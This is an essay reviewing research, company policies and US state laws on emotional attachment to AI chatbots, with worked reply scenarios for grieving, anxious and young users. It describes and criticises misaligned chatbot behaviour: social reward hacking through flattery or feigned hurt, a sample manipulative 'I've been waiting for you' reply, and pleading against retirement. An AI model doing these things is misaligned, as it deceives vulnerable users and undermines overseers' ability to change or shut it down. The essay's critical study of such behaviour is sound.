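Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, partly because of what rules might teach Claude. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. Replika users' complaints about scripted self-help advice suggest that this is a real problem. However, outsiders can't easily check a model's judgement. A researcher can count how often a model says "I love you", but not how often it correctly judged what a user would want on reflection.

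Under the constitution, Claude should also be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not tell even white lies, which seems to rule out telling Leo that it missed him unless it has good reason to think it did.

Anthropic says that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but the company studies how people use Claude for these purposes. It is right to do so, because people become attached to assistants whether or not the maker intended it.

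### How OpenAI measures emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that these signs appear in about 0.03% of messages.

Despite its wording, OpenAI's estimate is closer to a measure of dependence than of attachment. OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Ruth, who talked to ChatGPT at night after her husband died but kept seeing her daughter, probably wouldn't count.

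The estimate could be too low or too high. OpenAI can see only what people type, so it would miss a man who never mentions the friends he has dropped. False alarms are a serious problem when a condition is rare. If 1,500 users in a million showed these signs, software that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change considerably.

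The company had just updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, and it measured the effect on conversations about emotional reliance in three ways:

| Measure | Older model used for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer undesirable replies |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesirable replies |
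| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |

In the automated evaluation, undesirable replies fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction. The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, but they were comparing the update with a different older model, so the automated grader wasn't necessarily too generous. Across the sensitive topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 97% therefore shows that the replies fit OpenAI's guidelines, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of them.

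All three measures also cover only what ChatGPT wrote, not what users did next. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it, and then asks what makes talking to it easier. The question might help the user understand why they avoid people, or it might keep them talking to ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI could have given the update to a random half of users first and asked both halves a month later how often they had seen their friends.

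OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models. Its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, also report tests of how the models treat teenagers. The listed test areas include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, but not emotional reliance, even though OpenAI's rules on dependence are strictest for teenagers.

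In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported testing Claude for sycophancy and for how it handles suicide and self-harm. A model could pass both kinds of test and still be someone's only confidant.

### Which chatbots do the laws cover?

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Three lawyers, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compared them in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

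Many of these laws probably cover assistants as well as companion apps. For example, California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). This definition depends on what the system can do rather than why the company built it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people also use ChatGPT to discuss personal matters such as divorce. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law would cover.

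Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define the term even more broadly, to cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business use and other narrow functions.

It is reasonable for laws to cover AI assistants as well as companion apps, because assistants have far more users, and a law limited to apps that call themselves companions would be easy to avoid.

### What the laws do for adults

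All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what a chatbot should do when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being referred to help.

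Under SB 243, a company has to disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also publish its suicide procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

Disclosure prevents a real deception, but it probably does little to prevent attachment, since Replika users already know that their companions are software.

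SB 243 doesn't stop a companion chatbot from begging an adult every night not to leave, as long as the user knows it is AI and the company has a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Such pleas are the behaviour most likely to make an adult feel responsible for a chatbot.

### What the laws do for minors

Ten of the twelve laws have stricter rules for minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these rules generally require companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative ways of prolonging use (such as points or rewards), and emotional manipulation and dependence (such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help). Many of the laws apply these rules only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, but Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages in some circumstances.

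Connecticut's law is stricter than those that require "reasonable measures", which a company can satisfy even if its chatbot occasionally produces a harmful response. It bars companies from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Language models can produce almost any text if someone tries hard enough, so a strict reading could keep most of them away from minors.

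California's first rules for minors were modest. SB 243 requires a chatbot's operator to remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break, at least every three hours of continuous conversation. The law wouldn't require any reminder for a 16-year-old who talked to a companion for two hours every night, although 14 hours a week is enough to crowd out friends.

In September 2026, California went further with SB 1119, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2026), which amends SB 243 and adds a new chapter on children's safety. The law will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave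 him tips. OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

A time limit addresses heavy use more directly than a reminder does, but it doesn't distinguish between using a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a parent and using it to avoid that conversation. Parental alerts could save lives. But some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it can alert their parents, and they won't necessarily confide in a person instead.

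### New York's ban on relationship-seeking

New York has gone furthest in regulating how chatbots relate to users. Its first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and has no special rules for minors. On 28 October 2026 the governor signed a second law, S9051B, which bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. The second law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

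As described by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the banned features include:

- suggesting that the AI is human, or deceiving users about whether it is sentient
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattering the user

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law forbids building emotional dependency. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for violations, and the public will be able to report companies through a website.

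Most of these bans target relationship-seeking behaviour, which increased separation distress in the month-long steering trial. The bill's sponsor was also concerned about chatbots making users feel guilty, and the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users set them aside (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). De Freitas tested such emotional appeals only on adults.

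Other parts of the law have less evidence behind them. According to Brinsa, it also restricts a chatbot's use of what a child confided the day before. In the trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on attachment, though it might matter more for a 13-year-old or over a year. Forgetting also has a drawback, because a chatbot that has forgotten a girl's plan to join the swimming team can't ask her how the first practice went.

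The bans on flattery and personal opinions could also discourage useful encouragement and honest disagreement. A chatbot can still give a teenager specific reasons why her plan is good or bad, as long as it doesn't present them as its own opinion. But a company worried about a $25,000 penalty may make its chatbot bland to be safe. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* includes a section on rulemaking, so regulations could clarify how encouragement differs from flattery.

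The law may also change how chatbots treat adults. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will have to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which doesn't require government identification. Brinsa argues that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, and that every user will get the child's version until a company establishes that they are an adult. If so, Leo would get a chatbot that makes no emotional appeals until he proves his age, and could then switch to one that does.

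### How the rules compare

| Rule | Claims to be human or have feelings | Dependence and engagement | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No implied feelings or consciousness with teenagers | No undermining of human relationships, for users of any age | OpenAI |
| Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude | No deception, including about itself | No fostering of reliance against a person's real interest | Anthropic |
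| California's SB 243 | Disclosure to anyone who might be misled, and to all known minors | Break reminders for minors | Injured users |
| New York's S9051B | No pretending to be human with minors | No emotional appeals, flattery or building of dependency with minors | The state's attorney general |

The companies' rules cover more of what makes people dependent, but users can't enforce them, and companies can change them at any time. The laws are enforceable but focus on things that are easier to prove, such as a missing disclosure. Leo would struggle to prove in court that a chatbot had made him want to see his friends less.

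The largest gap in current requirements is what a company owes users when it changes or withdraws a companion. SB 243 has no rule on this, and it is not among the main themes that Tobey and colleagues found in the twelve state laws. OpenAI chose its own notice periods, giving users 15 days before retiring GPT-4o, 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5 in June 2026, and 90 days before retiring o3 in August.

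New laws can also cause such losses. A 15-year-old in New York may now have an AI companion that says it is her friend and remembers what she told it yesterday. If its maker waits until 1 January to comply, the companion could suddenly deny that they were ever friends. Companies have had since 28 October to prepare their youngest users for the change.

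## How should a model respond to a user who is attached to it?

Laws and company rules mostly list things a chatbot must not say, and give less guidance on what it should say to someone who already loves it. On present evidence, it should go on comforting that person, tell the truth about what it is, and help with steps the person wants to take without taking over. Nobody has tested this combination on attached users, so it is an inference from research on couples, trials whose participants were mostly not attached, and users' accounts of what has hurt or helped them.

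### Why satisfying the user is not enough

Giving attached users whatever they ask for can serve them badly, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Researchers who try to align AI with human goals usually assume that those goals are stable and come from outside the conversation, but a long relationship with a chatbot can change them. If Leo, the anxious student, spends a year with a chatbot that never disagrees with him, he may lose patience with friends who do, and then rate the chatbot even more highly. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose socioaffective alignment, which means judging an AI system by how it behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together.

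They call one way of failing "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its makers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. A chatbot whose training rewards high ratings or long conversations might learn to flatter people, or to seem hurt when they leave, at the expense of their long-term wellbeing, even if nobody at the company intends it.

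Evidence from Claude suggests that ratings are a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to disempower users, meaning to leave them with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really theirs, or to lead them to act against their values. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

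The potential was also higher when users seemed strongly attached. Attachment may make people more likely to believe a chatbot, or a crisis could lead someone to become attached to a chatbot and ask it what to do. In either case, a chatbot has more reason than usual to be careful about agreeing with the user.

### A widow at three in the morning

Suppose Ruth's husband, Tom, died six weeks ago. She has written to a chatbot every night since, and tonight she writes that everyone else has moved on and only the chatbot understands. Here are three replies it could give.

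A reply that deepens the bond might say, "I do understand, Ruth, in a way other people can't. I've been waiting for you all day. You never have to explain yourself to anyone while you have me."

**Disclaimer and hotline.** "I'm sorry for your loss. I am an AI and cannot provide emotional support. Please contact a mental health professional, or call 988 if you are in crisis."

A model can comfort the user, be truthful about its limits and encourage a step toward someone else, as in this reply: "Six weeks is a very short time after forty years. You can tell me about him for as long as you like tonight. I only know Tom from what you've written, though, and I've never lost anyone. Does your daughter know how bad the nights are? If not, what makes it hard to tell her?"

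The three parts of a secure base that Feeney and Thrush identified in married couples give a way to compare them.

| Reply | Availability | Encouragement | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepening the bond** | High tonight, but it implies a permanence the company may not provide | None, since it gives her a reason to confide in nobody else | Poor, because it comes between Ruth and her family |
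| **Disclaimer and hotline** | Poor, because it closes the conversation | Little, since the service may not suit her | Mixed, because she is free to ignore it but nobody asked what she needed |
| **Comfort, truth and a step** | Good, within what a chatbot can offer | Some, since it treats talking to her daughter as something she can do | Good, as long as she can ignore the question |

Ruth might well like the first reply best, but the chatbot did not wait for her all day, and her daughter, who has lost her father, probably understands a good deal. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish emotional support from endorsing a person's beliefs. A chatbot can acknowledge that Ruth feels alone without agreeing that nobody else understands her.

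There is a serious case for the second reply. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) describes a survey of 53 people and interviews with six chatbot users and ten mental health professionals. The professionals generally supported referring people to human help, partly because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take what a chatbot says. Yet one professional said that giving only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them", and a user whose chatbot told him to see a doctor felt he was being treated like a child.

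A crisis line is also the wrong service for ordinary grief. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of what models recommend for mental health problems, some models suggested support groups or grief counselling for people with uncomplicated bereavement. A group of widows would answer Ruth's complaint, because its members would understand. If she had written that she wanted to be with Tom, the chatbot should have asked plainly whether she was thinking of killing herself and included a crisis number.

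The third reply reminds Ruth that the chatbot never knew Tom because she has just said that it understands her, and leaving that uncorrected would be a small deception. Some people would cut the reminder, since Ruth knows she is talking to software and it may sting at that hour. But it is a single sentence responding to what she said, which is very different from a warning attached to every message. A user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* complained that stock phrases in a chatbot's replies pollute the voice that is supposed to support her.

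The comfort has to be about Ruth's own loss. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companionship in Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from merely performed warmth, and reports that the leading models fail mostly at real support. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) found that small models often gave general reassurance that could play down a person's concern. Telling Ruth that Tom would want her to be happy would be the same kind of reassurance, and could play down her loss.

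Asking about her daughter leaves the next step to Ruth. She might answer that her daughter cries whenever Tom's name comes up, and the chatbot could then help her think about how to begin. It should not write the message unless she asks. Sharma and colleagues found that some people who sent messages Claude had written for them regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Asking about other people makes sense for most heavy users, because most have someone. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of conversations in which people relied on Claude at least moderately involved someone whose human support had collapsed, while most involved someone with partial support. If Ruth had no daughter and no friends, asking who else she could talk to might hurt her, and suggesting the widows' group would be better.

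The chatbot should not ask Ruth about her daughter every night. Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw on the dual process model of bereavement, in which people adapt by alternating between confronting the loss and attending to the rest of their lives. Some nights Ruth may only want to describe how Tom sang in the car. On others she may want help with the tax return he used to do. The chatbot would keep her focused on the loss if it always asked for more memories, or rush her away from it if it always proposed a next step.

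### When a referral sounds like rejection

Suppose Leo has barely slept in the two weeks since his breakup, and his chatbot suggests the university counselling service. He takes this as proof that even a machine has had enough of him. A man interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* had a similar reaction when ChatGPT stopped discussing something with him, and said he felt like he "was losing a friend".

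Chatbots differ widely in how they respond when a user declines a referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots and then refused outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

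The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", although it also asked whether the user was safe. Leo would love to hear that, but it offers him the chatbot in place of the help he has refused.

Repeating the referral is not much better. Nepal and colleagues found that only 2% of 8,818 replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the person from getting it. Leo might be afraid that a counsellor will find him pathetic, or the waiting list might be four months long, and these problems need different answers. The chatbot could also tell him that he can write again after the appointment, so that he doesn't have to choose between the chatbot and the counsellor. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. It seems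 reasonable to return to the subject several times with someone who may be suicidal, and once or twice with someone who is lonely.

One professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested having the AI ask users whom they had called, relying on their reluctance to disappoint an AI they care about. This might work, and friends do it to each other. But it would make Leo responsible for the feelings of something that may have none, and he might lie to avoid letting it down. The chatbot can ask how he got on without acting disappointed.

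Leo also wants reassurance. Anderson and colleagues discuss a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably busy. That answer may be fine once, but repeating it for several weeks delays an honest look at the relationship. By the fifth time Leo asks in an evening, the chatbot could point out that its answers don't seem to reassure him for long, and ask what he would do if the answer he fears were true.

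### "Do you love me?"

Leo asks because he doubts that anyone could love him, and a yes can't settle that doubt because the chatbot would say yes to anybody. Yes still sounds like the kindest answer, since he knows he is talking to software, the word would comfort him, and a blunt no might feel like a second breakup.

The chatbot could tell Leo, "I don't love you the way a person could. I don't think about you between conversations, and you won't hurt me by leaving. Your feelings are real, though. What made you ask tonight?" This is better than "I am a program and feel nothing," which is colder than it needs to be and claims more certainty about machine minds than anyone has. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) argues that people cannot be friends with AI agents. Kirk and colleagues think that what matters is mainly whether the user perceives a relationship. The chatbot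 can take Leo's feelings seriously without pretending to return them or settling that dispute.

Telling a user that leaving won't hurt the model is especially useful, because some users feel guilty about abandoning a chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends a similar reassurance, "I don't experience distress when offline." It also suggests that a companion could ease a user's guilt by leaving to explore other activities or relationships. That story might comfort some users, but it would be false, and an anxious user might think the chatbot had found somebody better.

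De Freitas would keep the features he thinks support secure attachment, such as availability, empathy and validation, and remove simulated distress and appeals to guilt. This division is sensible if validation means accepting people's feelings rather than praising their decisions.

A different rule applies in fiction. If Leo is writing a love story with the chatbot and asks the heroine it plays whether she loves him, it can say yes in character. But if he seems to be asking on his own behalf, the chatbot should drop the character and answer as itself.

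### A first disclosure

Martin is 52 and has never told anyone that his father beat him. He mentions it to a chatbot in one sentence, halfway through a question about his own son. If the chatbot immediately recommends a therapist, an avoidant man like Martin could easily conclude that he should have kept quiet. A user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* found it easier to be honest with a chatbot "without thinking what somebody else is gonna think of me". But when he mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he aged, the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor, and he began to worry about what would happen to the information.

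The chatbot should acknowledge what Martin wrote, let him decide whether to say more, and still answer the question about his son. Patience has a drawback, though, because a man who confides only in software learns little about whether he can rely on people. On a later evening, the chatbot could ask how it felt to write that sentence and whether there is anyone else he would want to know about it. He might find it easier to show his doctor what he has already written than to say it aloud.

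A model must not promise to keep a user's secret, because the company may store the conversation. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that the law could protect companion records because they are so sensitive. Without that protection, the model can't guarantee that the secret will stay private.

### Someone who prefers AI company

One woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* talks to chatbots a lot because she has a disability and saves her energy for the people she can be with. She said losing ChatGPT would not fill her social calendar: "It would just mean I was more alone and more sad." *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly says that romantic AI companions may give isolated or socially anxious people support they could not otherwise get.

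According to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But a finding about the average user can't show that this woman would be happier without her chatbot. The chatbot should tell her about such research if she asks, and otherwise not try to change how she uses it. It should not end every conversation by asking about her friends.

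One objection is that the relationship may have caused her contentment. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may eventually stop missing them, the kind of change that worries Kirk and colleagues. But marriages and careers also change what people want, and we rarely tell contented people to leave them for that reason. It is more useful to notice whether a person is giving up something they still value. If she says she misses her choir, the chatbot can ask what keeps her from going.

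### A model that is about to change

Suppose a user hears that a company will retire the model she talks to, and asks it whether this is true. Its training data may not include the answer, because the company may have decided after training ended. The model should tell her this, look for an announcement if it can search the web, and explain how to save her conversations.

"I'll always be here" would be a false promise, because one party can change the relationship alone. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) has a name for this power in its title. "The new model will be just like me" is no safer a promise. Honesty may make some people start grieving for a change they would hardly have noticed, but this user has asked, and she can't prepare for the change unless she knows about it.

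The model should not plead to stay. Kirk and colleagues point out that using emotional tactics to keep a relationship from ending violates corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without resistance. If a model told a million attached users that it was afraid of retirement, many would defend it whether or not it was safe.

### A child

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot at two in the morning that it is her only friend. Adults limit what children may do for their own good, so the chatbot can be firmer with her than with an adult. It should refuse romance, mention that it is late on a school night, and let her go as soon as she says goodnight. Namvarpour and colleagues propose the CARE framework, which stands for comprehensive needs, attachment-awareness, respectful empathy and ease of exit. Some of the teenagers whose posts they studied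 used the app less after realising that it was harming them.

A chatbot shouldn't automatically tell a child to talk to her parents. Her mother may be the best person to help if she is lonely at a new school, but not if someone at home is hurting her. The chatbot should ask which adult she trusts and help her plan what to say first. If she is in danger, it should keep bringing up the idea of telling an adult, even when she wants to drop the subject. Some children will stop confiding in a chatbot that does this, which is a real loss, but a child in danger needs an adult who can act.

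### Should a chatbot guess someone's attachment style?

Leo may need encouragement, and Martin may need to find that people are reliable, so a chatbot could try to identify each user's attachment style and adapt to it. In *The Language of Attachment*, Bredgaard, Trinhammer and Bassignana (2025) tested how well language models can identify these styles, using therapy transcripts from 78 patients whose styles trained coders had already classified. They trained the models on transcripts from 66 patients, then had them label passages from the other 12 as secure, anxious or avoidant.

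On average, the models were right about 60% of the time, and 67% when five versions voted. These figures are inflated because the models overused the most common label, anxious. Averaged across the three styles, the voting system recognised only 48% of the passages that belonged to each, compared with 33% for random guessing. Today's models may do much better, but even a perfect description of how Leo behaves with a therapist would be a weak guide to how he will behave with a chatbot, since Yang and Oshio found only a weak link between anxiety toward people and anxiety toward AI.

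Misjudging a user's attachment style could also do harm. Bredgaard and colleagues think that confusing anxious patients with avoidant ones is probably among the more damaging errors in therapy. A chatbot that mistook Leo for avoidant might give him space, and he would feel ignored. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* notes that the European Union's AI Act raises serious concerns about systems that infer emotions, including their limited reliability and the risk of discrimination. A stored note that Leo fears abandonment would also help anyone trying to sell him a subscription.

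A chatbot can adapt without such a label. If Leo has asked the same question five times, it can ask whether he wants it to listen, help him decide or challenge him. He can correct it if it misunderstands, which he can't do with a classification he never sees.

### The paternalism objection

*Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours designing AI to help people flourish, raises the questions of when a system may resist someone's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term good, and who is entitled to define that good. Suppose Ruth, who is 71 and has run a household for forty years, wants to spend her nights talking to a chatbot. The company that runs it has no obvious right to steer her toward her daughter, and it is poorly placed to define her long-term good because it profits from the conversations.

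Even if a chatbot knows Ruth well after she has confided in it for a hundred nights, that may not give it any more right to interfere in her life. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard consider several reasons why closeness might excuse paternalism, including vulnerability and special knowledge of the other person, and reject them all.

However, much of what this section recommends is not paternalistic. A chatbot that won't say it loves Ruth is refusing to deceive her, which doesn't restrict her freedom. Asking her a question she can ignore hardly restricts it either. The objection is strong if the chatbot cuts conversations short for her own good, or keeps mentioning her daughter after she has asked it to stop.

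Anderson and colleagues answer the objection by letting users choose. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether the chatbot does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them. If it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and they could overrule it. Ruth might tell it one afternoon, "If I'm still writing at three in the morning in June, remind me about the widows' group." The reminder would then be her own plan, and the chatbot would drop it if she said "not tonight".

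This assumes that people can judge, on reflection, what they want from a chatbot. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied partly support that assumption. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average overall, but below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it. However, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him may sincerely endorse the chatbot even after long reflection. People's considered approval is therefore more reliable when they have accurate information and have spent some time away from the chatbot.

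If the mode is optional, people who most need a chatbot to challenge them may never turn it on, and everyone else still gets some default. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels also steer people. The fairest default would be the one most users would choose after learning how such relationships tend to turn out. Researchers could identify that default by asking people who have had these relationships.

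### How to tell whether it works

Time spent with a chatbot can't show whether it is helping. Ruth might write less because she is sleeping, because its questions annoy her, or because she has moved to a companion app that says it loves her. Satisfaction is no better, since people may like flattery and resent a useful question. Anderson and colleagues recommend asking willing users days or weeks later about outcomes such as regret and progress toward their goals. For attached users, the most useful questions concern what they do outside the chat:

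| Question after several months | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did you turn to on your worst recent day? | A person, or a person as well as the chatbot | Only the chatbot, when it used to be a friend |
| How many people did you spend time with last week? | As many as before, or more | Fewer, and you miss them |
| Did you do what you said you wanted to do? | Yes, mostly by your own efforts | You discussed it every week and never began |
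| What happened when the chatbot was unavailable? | You were sorry, but managed | You couldn't make ordinary decisions |
| Do you regret anything it helped you decide or write? | No, and the words still feel like yours | You acted against your own judgement |

No single answer is enough to show whether a user is doing well. The disabled woman who saves her energy for a few people could meet nobody new and still be doing well, so the questions compare people with their own past and their own aims.

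A trial that compares an encouraging chatbot with a merely reassuring one could use these questions. Independent researchers should ask them, because attached users may give the chatbot whatever answers they think will please it. The researchers should also count how many participants became much worse off.

Such a study would require people to tell researchers about their friendships and their bad nights, and some of the most dependent users would refuse. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy risk and want companies to collect as little as possible, with consent. They would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and use them for training only once the measures have proved sound. The order matters because a chatbot rewarded in training for how many friends its users saw might learn to nag them about seeing friends.
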